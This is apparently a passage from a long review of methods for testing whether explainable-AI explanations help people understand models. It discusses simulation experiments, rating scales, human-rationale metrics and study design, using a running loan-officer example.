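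In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model, and a visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message in red that pointed out the unusual layout. Without the message, the visible formula again made people worse at correcting the model, but with it the formula made no significant difference. This experiment also left out the step in which people guessed the model's price, so their own inflated guesses cannot be the only reason for the harm.

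An officer at Ruth's bank could have the same problem. An officer who has learned exactly how many points each £1,000 of income adds may predict a score perfectly but not notice that the applicant typed an extra zero in the income field.

### A range instead of a single value

Those experiments used a simple formula. A more recent experiment, in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), used a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to understand. It compared two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual would tell Ruth that she would have got the loan with debts of £2,000, while an interval counterfactual would give her a range, such as any amount between £500 and £2,000.

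In a study by Röber and colleagues, 236 participants valued Dutch houses with an AI's help. Each participant was given either no explanation, SHAP attributions, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. For the first 20 houses, they saw the AI's valuation and estimated the true value. People with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer to the true value than people with no explanation. People with point counterfactuals did not (p = 0.079), nor did those with attributions (p = 0.163). The researchers conclude that interval counterfactuals improve understanding of the model and are better than the other explanations.

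The experiment does not firmly support either conclusion. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so it does not show that intervals are better than points. Participants also had to estimate what the house was worth, which tests their judgment of houses rather than their understanding of the AI. For the next 20 houses, they had to predict the AI's valuation before seeing it, a task known as forward simulation. No group did significantly better than another.

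The improvement on the first task may have come from greater reliance on the AI. In the last part of the experiment, people chose whether to value each house themselves or leave it to the AI. When they could see all the details of the house, those who had seen interval counterfactuals left it to the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations. People also tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. So someone who stayed closer to the AI's number during the first task would have scored better without understanding the AI any better.

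### Would the model decide as I would?

In the apartment experiments, people who couldn't see the formula underestimated the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these people assumed the model would account for the odd layout, as they did themselves.

People's habit of assuming that a model will decide as they would is the main confound in tests of understanding. Suppose a loan officer would never lend to someone with five missed payments and predicts that the model won't either. When the model refuses the loan, the officer's prediction is scored as correct, even though it relied only on knowledge of lending.

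Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a formal account of what such tests measure. For an applicant's form *x*, they define three functions:

- *f*(*x*) is the right answer, here whether the applicant will repay.
- *g*(*x*) is the model's answer.
- *z*(*x*) is 1 if the model is wrong, meaning that *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 if it is right.

A person has an approximation of each of the three, written *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ, and understands each to the extent that the approximation matches it. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies with human participants, and every quantitative behavioural measure they knew of concerned one of the three. Forward and counterfactual simulation test *g*ᴴ, and spotting errors tests *z*ᴴ. The accuracy of the decisions people make with an AI's help tests *f*ᴴ, and Röber and colleagues used this measure for their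 first 20 houses.

When there are only two possible answers and people can see the model's answer, *f*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ are equivalent, because anyone who knows that the model was wrong to refuse a loan also knows that the bank should have lent. When a loan officer correctly overrules the model, the decision alone doesn't show whether the officer noticed something wrong with the model or just judged the applicant well.

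What people can learn from an explanation also depends on *H*, their own intuitions about the task, which may be right or wrong. In what Chen and colleagues call an emulation task, such as naming the object in a photograph, people already know the right answer, so they can tell from the model's output whether it is wrong. In a discovery task, such as predicting who will repay a loan, they don't know the right answer.

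The paper proves two theorems about explanations that a program computes from the model alone, as LIME, SHAP and most counterfactual methods do:

1. If people cannot see the model's answer, the explanation can help them to predict it.
2. If they can see the model's answer, the explanation cannot improve their knowledge of the right answer, or of whether the model is wrong, unless they bring some intuition about the task.

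The argument for the second theorem is that the explanation depends only on the form and the model, so once both are known, it adds no information about whether the applicant will repay. Chen and colleagues also assume that *g*(*x*) is the best answer the model can provide, so the explanation cannot contain a better one. They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and wants to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but cannot tell whether the association is correct.

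Unlike the alien, a loan officer may know that a postcode is a poor reason to refuse anyone a loan, or that higher debts should lower a score. Chen and colleagues call these intuitions about relevance and mechanism, and the explanation gives the officer a chance to use them.

One could object that the second theorem takes the whole model as given, while a real officer sees only its answer. If an explanation showed that Ruth had narrowly missed the threshold, the officer might reasonably suspect that her refusal was more likely than most to be a mistake. That wouldn't justify reversing the decision, but it would help the officer choose which refusals to check, even without any knowledge of lending. The theorem is more convincing as a warning that an explanation cannot supply the judgment needed to overrule a model.

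Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers made up the AI's predictions and explanations. For 106 of the participants, they replaced the words "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", so that these participants could not use most of what they knew about the task. These participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

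The 70 participants who thought that education mattered more than age and that both raised income agreed with the AI 90.7% of the time when the explanation was that it had relied on education. They agreed with the same predictions 83.6% of the time when the explanation was that it had relied on age, so the explanation must have made the difference. The paper says that the experiment does not directly test the theorems. The experiment measured agreement, so it shows that intuitions affect how people use explanations, but not that intuitions help people find errors.

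Researchers can remove the confound of people's intuitions by choosing a task about which nobody has any, as Baer and colleagues did with their random lines. But loan officers need their intuitions about loans to catch a model's errors. A test that excludes intuitions can therefore show whether an explanation helps people predict a model, but not whether it would help a loan officer overrule one.

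### A theory of how people read saliency maps

The other option is to measure what people expect and take it into account. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people begin by assuming the AI will classify a picture as they would. They then compare its saliency map with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible label. If *x* is the picture, *e* the map and *c* a label, Bayes' rule gives their belief that the AI chose *c*:

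P(*c* | *e*, *x*) = p(*e* | *c*, *x*) P(*c* | *x*) ÷ Σ p(*e* | *c*′, *x*) P(*c*′ | *x*)

The sum runs over all the labels on offer. P(*c* | *x*) is what people believe before they see the map. The other term says how well the map fits the label:

p(*e* | *c*, *x*) = *λ* exp[−*λ*(1 − *s*)]

Here *s* is the similarity between the AI's map and the one people would draw for *c*. It is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they highlight entirely different places. *λ* sets how sharply belief falls as the maps become less similar, and the researchers fit it to the data.

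Suppose a picture shows a toaster and a quill, and people think there is a 70% chance that the AI's answer was "toaster". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map they would draw for the toaster and 0.8 to the one they would draw for the quill. With an invented *λ* of 4, the AI's map multiplies the odds on "quill" by exp[4 × (0.8 − 0.3)] = 7.4. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to about 3.2, which is a probability of 76%.

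Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. For each picture, participants chose which of two labels the AI had given it. One of the two labels was always the correct one for the picture. Forty-one people saw no explanations, and their answers provided the starting beliefs. Another 46 saw saliency maps. Separate groups marked the regions that they thought mattered for each label.

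Without explanations, people expected the AI to give the correct label 73% of the time, although it did so for only about a third of the pictures. This fits the idea that people project their own judgments onto the AI, but they may just have believed that AIs are usually accurate. Saliency maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about three points less accurate when it was right. The maps helped most where the AI had looked at something people did not expect.

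The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers across the pictures (0.86). Part of that agreement comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers measured and put into the formula. The full theory still did significantly better than the starting beliefs alone, and better than versions with a less natural measure of similarity or a different curve. But people have to draw maps for every new picture, so for now the theory saves researchers little work.

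These results also show that a simulatability gain depends heavily on which test items the researcher chooses. Two-thirds of the pictures were ones that the AI got wrong, and the average gain was eight points. If the same effects held for a classifier that was right nine times out of ten, there would be an average loss of about one point on a typical sample of its work, and the same maps could look useless.

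### Did they read the explanation correctly?

A person who fails one of these tests may have read too much into the explanation, as the credit-card applicants whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed did. Good design may not prevent this. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations, and were overconfident when they did.

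Xuan and colleagues (2026) recommend including some questions that participants cannot answer from the explanation, and offering "cannot tell from this explanation" as a choice. Such questions are realistic, since 77.5% of the questions participants asked the chatbots in their online study went beyond the explanation on the screen.

The researcher has to score questions that the explanation answers separately from questions that it doesn't. Six of the ten questions in that study had no answer in the explanation, so a participant who always chose "cannot tell" would have scored 60%. People who saw attributions with only a short note averaged 49.3% overall. By total score, someone who chose "cannot tell" every time without reading anything would have ranked above most people who tried.

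At the bank, the researcher could show an officer the attribution list for Ruth and ask which entry counted most against her and whether a higher income would raise her score. The list answers only the first question. An officer who confidently answers the second has misread the list, and a more faithful list would not fix that. If the officer reads the list correctly but still cannot predict what the model will do, the list may be unfaithful, or it may leave out what the officer needs to know.

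## Can ratings or human-written explanations replace a test of understanding?

To test understanding, researchers have to spend time writing questions with right answers and recruit people to answer them. Many use a substitute. Some ask people to rate an explanation on a questionnaire, while others score it by how closely it matches a person's explanation.

### Building a questionnaire

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which researchers still use, for instance in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025). People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements about an explanation, such as that it seems complete or that it shows how accurate the system is. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system.

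Researchers also have to validate a scale, which means gathering evidence that it measures what they want it to. Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one about irrelevant details, which many had found confusing. They then checked whether people's answers to the different statements went together. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* statements with an average correlation of *r* is roughly

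alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

A value of 1 means that the answers rise and fall together perfectly. The satisfaction scale had an alpha of 0.86.

Finally, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. (Eight statements rated from 1 to 5 can add up to only 40, so the volunteers must have used a longer version or a different way of scoring.)

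None of these steps compared ratings with what people had understood. Alpha would be just as high even if everyone who felt they understood the system was mistaken. The bad explanations were sparse as well as partly wrong, so the volunteers may have rated them lower for lacking detail. An updated version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

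### Feeling able to predict

A questionnaire about prediction might do better, because researchers can check the answers against people's actual predictions. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed one with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Six experts and 25 potential users helped them narrow down 60 candidate statements. Then 200 people rated a made-up system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The average correlation between the final six statements was 0.804, which gives an alpha of 0.961.

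The shape system had five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently the system behaved. People's ratings differed between versions broadly as they should have, which is good evidence that the scale responds to real differences in predictability.

The scale did less well in a second study, where 200 people tried to predict whether a program would label restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up a score for each word, so an explanation that displayed those scores was faithful by design. Participants studied 20 examples. Some participants saw a heatmap over the words, some saw a bar chart and some saw no explanation. Two further groups also saw no explanations, and the researchers made the program less consistent for them by adding random noise to the word scores.

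People felt better able to predict the program with heatmaps than with bar charts carrying the same information, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on how well they actually predicted it. Noise made people's predictions worse but did not significantly lower their ratings. Each noise level had only 25 participants, so the study could have missed a small drop in ratings.

The simple correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.05. But when Schuff and colleagues used a more flexible statistical model that accounted for other factors, they found that people who felt better able to predict the program were moderately better at predicting it, while people who trusted it more were worse. The ratings therefore contain some information, but a designer who used them to choose between a heatmap and a bar chart would have claimed an improvement that did not show up in people's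 predictions.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth explains why the scale worked for shapes but not for reviews. Everyone can tell whether a review is positive, so people may have mistaken their own judgment for knowledge of the program. Using unfamiliar material doesn't fully solve the problem, since Baer and colleagues used random lines and also found only a weak link between ratings and accuracy.

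### Plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether ratings and simplified tasks predict how well people make decisions with an AI's help. Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong about six of them. Its explanations either showed four other plates it had classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had identified, sometimes wrongly.

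In the first experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who got explanations saw similar plates for half of the photographs and ingredient lists for the other half.

| Measure | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding: similar plates | Deciding: ingredients |
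|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI or its explanation was wrong | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

In the first experiment, people preferred similar plates to ingredient lists, and the choice made no difference to accuracy. Neither result held for people making decisions in the second experiment, so running only the first would have been misleading. Ratings from the second experiment would have been misleading too, because people trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them.

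Explanations helped overall. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with only the AI's answer, and 46% with no AI. But someone who always copied the AI would have been right on about 75% of the plates.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people avoid mental effort when they can. Predicting the AI's answers forced people to study the explanations, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. People making their own decisions could skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. When 11 other people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations.

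Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But they tested only two kinds of explanation on one subject, so their results can show that ratings and simplified tasks sometimes mislead, not how often. The prediction task was also a weak test of understanding. People could see the explanation as they answered, and since they knew the true fat content, they may often have given the true answer when the AI was about to get it wrong, rather than predicting the AI's error.

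*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) notes that Buçinca and colleagues recommend measuring how well a person and an AI perform together, and concludes from this that metrics should fit a system's goals. Joint performance would be the wrong measure for Ruth, because she doesn't make decisions together with the bank's model.

### A result based only on ratings

Some studies still rely on ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked whether a language model could make the charts and heatmaps of explainable AI easier to follow. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seven of these visuals, with some background on each, and had it write a short explanation for each one. Then 128 people looked at all seven both with and without the explanations.

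With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a 5-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant, and reported understanding rose in all seven cases. The increases were about the same among the 75 people who passed every attention check, so careless answers probably didn't cause them.

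The study shows that people feel they understand a chart better when it comes with text. It did not test whether the text helped them predict the model or spot its errors. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or only created an illusion of it, and they leave objective tests to future work.

The text may also have raised ratings by praising the system. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to end with how the chart helps real users and to mention any improvements in accuracy. For a heatmap of a circuit board, it wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a good reason to trust the heatmap, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

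Ratings are still the right measure of whether people find an explanation usable and would be willing to use it. A chart that loan officers find too confusing to look at won't help them, however faithful it is. Researchers can also learn from low ratings that people may give up on something that works. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. A researcher who asked only how much the students felt they had learned would have recommended the lectures.

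### Matching the words people mark

The other substitute is usually to score the overlap between the words a model's explanation highlights and the words annotators marked to justify a label.

Suppose an annotator labels the film review "Slow at first, but beautifully acted and deeply moving" as positive and marks "beautifully acted" and "deeply moving". The model's explanation highlights "slow", "beautifully" and "moving", two of which the annotator also marked.

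- precision = shared words ÷ words the explanation highlights = 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67
- recall = shared words ÷ words the annotator marked = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.57

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. *ERASER*, the collection that helped establish comprehensiveness and sufficiency, uses these scores too. It also counts near misses as matches if the intersection over union of the highlighted and marked passages is above 0.5. Its seven datasets range from pairs of short sentences to full reports of medical trials, in which doctors marked the evidence.

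People don't always agree on which words to mark. When *ERASER* compared people's marks with the majority's or with existing ones, the average F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 across six of the datasets. A model's explanation can therefore get less than a perfect score just because annotators differ.

The wording of the instructions also affects the score. Tan points out that one group of researchers asked annotators for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, while another asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. If the annotator of the invented review had marked only "deeply moving", the same explanation would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.57.

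### Why the label is right and why the model chose it

A more basic problem, raised by Jacovi and Goldberg, is that answer keys written by people show what a model should have used rather than what it did use. *ERASER* itself treats agreement with people as a measure of plausibility only.

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested how large this gap is. They scored the words that people had marked in six datasets as if those words were a model's explanation. They used four kinds of model, including logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) and RoBERTa (a neural network for text). They reversed the usual sufficiency score so that 1 was the best result for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

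If the words people marked were the ones models need, they should have scored well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler, less accurate models. Four individual cases show how the scores can go wrong.

| Task | What people marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | What went wrong |
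|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether an album came out in 1997 | Evidence that left out the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 | People omitted something the model needed |
| Decide whether a comment is a personal attack | One of two insults | 1.0 | 0.001 | The other insult was enough for the model |
| Decide whether "sits" contradicts "laying down" | The words that conflict | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model had not learned that they conflict |
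| Decide whether a polite comment is a personal attack | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model answers "no attack" even to a blank text |

The last case led Carton and colleagues to adjust the scores for what a model does with no text at all. When the marked words score somewhere between the blank text and the full text, their adjusted sufficiency comes to

(probability with the marked words alone − probability with a blank text) ÷ (probability with the full text − probability with a blank text)

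Suppose a model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.90 for a whole comment, 0.88 for the marked words and 0.87 for a blank text. Unadjusted sufficiency is 0.98, but adjusted sufficiency is 0.01 ÷ 0.03 = 0.33. After the adjustment, the marks on harmless comments were barely more informative than a blank text, as one would expect, since no particular words make a comment harmless.

A low score may come from poor annotations, the model or the metric. Whatever the cause, an explanation could match the annotators' marks perfectly and still misdescribe the model.

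### Can people explain their own answers?

If people's explanations are bad, matching them is a poor goal, even for plausibility. Tan gives several reasons to doubt their quality. The words people mark as evidence don't show how that evidence leads to the label. Written explanations can show this, but often don't. In one dataset, annotators explained why a sentence about men in green hats at a gay pride festival implies that men are attending a festival. One wrote that the men are attending the festival, which just repeats the conclusion.

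Tan's argument that explaining takes a deeper understanding than predicting comes from the psychologists Wilson and Keil. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does.

People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Tan cites research on admissions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences that were based on race. Similarly, a lender who felt uneasy about Ruth's postcode might sincerely blame her eight months in the job.

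According to Tan, people can often give a valid reason when an answer follows logically from a passage, even if they leave out steps. But people also readily explain wrong labels, so researchers can't assume that an explanation is valid just because a person wrote it.

Human annotations are best for measuring plausibility. The bank could check whether its messages resemble the reasons people normally give by comparing them with messages that loan officers write. It should first check that each message accurately describes the model.

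## How should a study be designed so that its result can be believed?

A test of understanding can mislead even when its questions have right answers, for example because the wrong people took it or because nobody knows how they would have done without the explanation. Boyd-Graber and colleagues advise researchers to name the user and the user's goal first, then choose the task, the measure and the participants based on these. Researchers often start with the task instead. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that researchers tend to reuse questionable protocols from earlier studies, and that their findings are hard to compare.

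### A study for the loan officers

Suppose the bank is deciding whether to show its loan officers a SHAP attribution list next to each of the model's decisions. The officers are the users, and their goal is to work out which decisions to overrule.

What an explanation has to do well depends on its purpose. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 XAI experts and 32 people with experience of investing to rate how much 12 qualities of an explanation matter for different purposes. For help with a decision, they rated showing how uncertain the AI is highest (4.31 out of 5). They rated covering everything the AI takes into account 3.34 for that purpose, but 4.28 for auditing a model. These ratings are opinions about what would help, and opinions have been a poor guide elsewhere in this field. Still, the high rating for showing uncertainty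 is a reason for the bank to check whether officers can tell when the model is unsure, which a simulation test doesn't measure.

For the task, each officer could go through 32 applications with the model's decisions and say whether the bank should lend. The researcher needs to know the right answers, but the bank only knows whether people repay if it lent to them. One solution is to run the model on loans the bank made before it had the model. Some of those borrowers will have repaid even though the model would have refused them. The borrowers are still not typical applicants, because an officer approved every one of them.

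The main measure could be the number of correct final decisions. The researcher should also count how many of the model's mistakes the officers corrected and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly reversed. An officer who reversed every refusal would correct all the wrong ones, but would also reverse all the right ones. A few prediction questions at the end would show whether officers who decided better also understood the model better.

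The participants should be working loan officers. If the bank instead wanted to test its messages to applicants like Ruth, the participants should be ordinary customers, and their task would be to say what to contest or change. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 papers with user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) warn against testing explanations of loan decisions only on computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work.

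A small trial run will catch many problems with the instructions. Boyd-Graber and colleagues planned a tutorial exercise in which people designed studies and then took part in each other's.

### What to compare the explanation with

The researcher could assign the officers at random to four groups. The scores here are invented.

| Group | What officers see with the application | Correct decisions out of 32 |
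|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | 19 |
| Answer only | The model's decision | 23 |
| Placebo | The decision and another applicant's attribution list | 24 |
| Explanation | The decision and the right attribution list | 24 |

If the researcher ran only the unaided and explanation groups, the lists would seem to add five correct decisions. The answer-only group shows that four of those come from seeing the model's decision. The placebo group shows that the fifth comes from having any list at all, whatever its content, perhaps because officers slow down when there is more to read.

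Dropping the groups without explanations and comparing only SHAP with LIME would be no better. Rong and colleagues point out that a comparison between explanation methods always has a winner, even if none of them is useful.

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but carries no information about the decision. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used one in an experiment with 796 people recruited online. In each of ten comparisons, participants judged which of two models would predict the prices of new Airbnb listings more accurately. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

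For each comparison, people saw both models' predictions for one listing, how far off each was, and a bar chart of the features that mattered most. Some charts showed SHAP values, and others showed the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of weighted sum. In the placebo group, the bars showed random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | Overall | 19 numeric features | Eight more features added |
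|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6 | 52.6 | 69.5 |
| Placebo | 54.8 | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Lasso | 54.2 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Ridge | 50.9 | 55.1 | 46.7 |

With the larger set of features, people got 60.2% right from random bars, compared with an expected score of about 50%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, although the instructions warned against this. Choosing that way would give the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with the larger set and five of the ten with the smaller one, which almost exactly matches the scores with random bars.

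SHAP's 69.5% was about nine points above the placebo group's score. Without that group, the only comparison would have been with guessing, which would have suggested a gain of nearly 20 points. People who saw the ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than people who saw random bars. Even the nine points may overstate SHAP's benefit, because people who saw SHAP charts may have had an easier choice between two models that differed more in accuracy. With the larger set of features, the two models that SHAP explained had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46.

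Placebo explanations are also useful for checking ratings. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved chess puzzles with an AI assistant. Useful explanations led to significantly higher scores than placebo ones, but people found the two about equally satisfying. Shymanski notes that XAI researchers still use placebos relatively little, and cites a study in which people agreed with an AI much more often when it gave them placebo explanations than when it gave none.

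The researcher has to choose the placebo carefully. If it is another applicant's list, officers may notice that the list doesn't fit the form and ignore it. If they believe it, the list may make their judgments worse, which would make the real explanation look good by comparison. Keeping the answer-only group lets the researcher detect this harm, because officers given a harmful placebo would score below that group.

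### Checks and plans

Before the test, the researcher could show officers a practice list with a red bar next to "existing debts" and ask whether the debts had raised or lowered the score. Without a comprehension check like this, a poor result could mean either that the explanation was useless or that the officers didn't know what red meant. Attention checks in long surveys similarly identify people who click through without reading.

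Removing people who fail these checks can bias the comparison between groups. Suppose 30% of the explanation group fail because their screen is harder to read, and only 5% of the answer-only group fail. If the researcher drops them all, the explanation group keeps only its more able members and will probably do better for that reason alone. It is safer to ask the questions before assigning people to groups, or to report the results with and without those who failed.

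Preregistration guards against chance results that come from trying many measures and reporting only those that worked. The researcher publishes the hypotheses, the measures, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people before collecting any data. Without this, someone who tries ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance threshold has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one significant result even if the explanation does nothing, and a reader who sees only that result can't tell that others were tried. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to publish the full analysis plan with its version history and to report any departures from it. It also recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims about AI.

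### How many people?

Researchers usually choose a sample size by accepting two risks. At the 5% level, they will find a difference 5% of the time when there is none. With 80% power, they will miss a real difference of the expected size 20% of the time. To compare the average scores of two separate groups, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

people, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.09, which is about the average effect of explanations in one pooled estimate, this comes to 15.68 ÷ 0.0081, or about 1,940 people per group.

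The table converts this into loan applications, on the assumption that officers' scores have a standard deviation of four out of 32.

| Difference in standard deviations | Difference in correct decisions out of 32 | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 2.9 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 175 |
| 0.09 | 0.4 | 1,940 |

Rong and colleagues found that studies averaged about 350 participants when each person saw only one condition and needed no special expertise. Split into two groups, a sample of that size is large enough to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, but would usually miss one of 0.09. Under the stricter significance threshold of 0.5%, detecting a difference of 0.09 takes about 3,290 people per group.

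A bank with 60 loan officers can therefore detect only a large benefit, and only if it uses two groups instead of four. It could use fewer people by having every officer work both with and without explanations. But officers can't forget what an explanation has taught them, so the order of the two conditions would affect the results. The bank could also give lay volunteers a simplified task. A study large enough to detect a benefit of 0.4 decisions in 32 would be a waste if the bank decided that it didn't care about a difference that small, as it might.

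### Showing that an explanation makes no difference

Many studies in this field find no significant difference, but that does not show that the explanation has no effect. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was. Everyone saw SHAP values, and some also saw a text explanation written either for that case or for a different one. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong text, and none of the differences was significant. Participants were significantly more confident with the right text than with none. They were also more confident with the wrong text than with none, and that difference was nearly significant.

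This is a useful warning about confidence, but it does not show that the right text did not improve accuracy. The plausible effects ranged from multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 0.68 to multiplying them by 2.28. Starting from 45% correct, that is a range of about 36% to 65%, so the text might have reduced accuracy or improved it a lot.

To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to state in advance what size of difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The bank might decide that fewer than one extra correct decision in 32 would not justify the cost of the lists. Suppose the study then finds no significant benefit. If the confidence interval for the benefit runs from −0.5 to 0.9, the bank can drop the lists, but if it runs from −1.5 to 1.9, the bank has learned very little. Baer and colleagues used this reasoning when they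 compared their two worst heatmaps. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) set the margin at 1% when comparing AI advice with explanations to a method of combining human and AI judgments made independently.

### How much research meets this standard?

Most papers on explainable AI don't test explanations with people, though estimates of the exact share vary widely. The most quoted figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and searched the titles and abstracts for signs of a test with people. They read the 253 papers that matched and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included a human evaluation.

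The search almost certainly missed many studies. A title or abstract matched only if it had a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The second set of words did not include "study" or "participants", so an abstract that reported "a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues read none of the other 18,001 papers. If only 5% of those had a human evaluation, that would add 900 and raise the share from 0.7% to 5.6%. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of the unread papers would have given a much better estimate. The total also includes papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which Suh and colleagues agree may not need this kind of test.

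Other counts are higher. In the position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had an evaluation with users. They also say that their figure of 0.7% would rise to only 7% if it were ten times too low. Tests with people are uncommon by any of these counts, though the exact figure of 0.7% is not reliable.

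Existing studies are often weak. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers were not reproducible, did not discuss their limitations, and did not include a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations. Most also used participants and settings unlike the real ones. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad explanation with grammatical errors.

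In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. In 88.2% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their sample size, not even a practical one such as a limited budget. Of the 152 studies meant to test lay people, 107 showed no sign that anyone had asked whether the participants had a technical background.

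Peters and Carman also found that 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Their rule was strict, and they counted a paper if it had even one broad sentence. For example, they would count "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations" as too broad, but accept "Participants preferred". Some of the papers' researchers may just have been writing loosely. But 127 of the 150 papers with broad conclusions also gave no reason for their sample size, which is harder to excuse.

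### Is it worth the cost?

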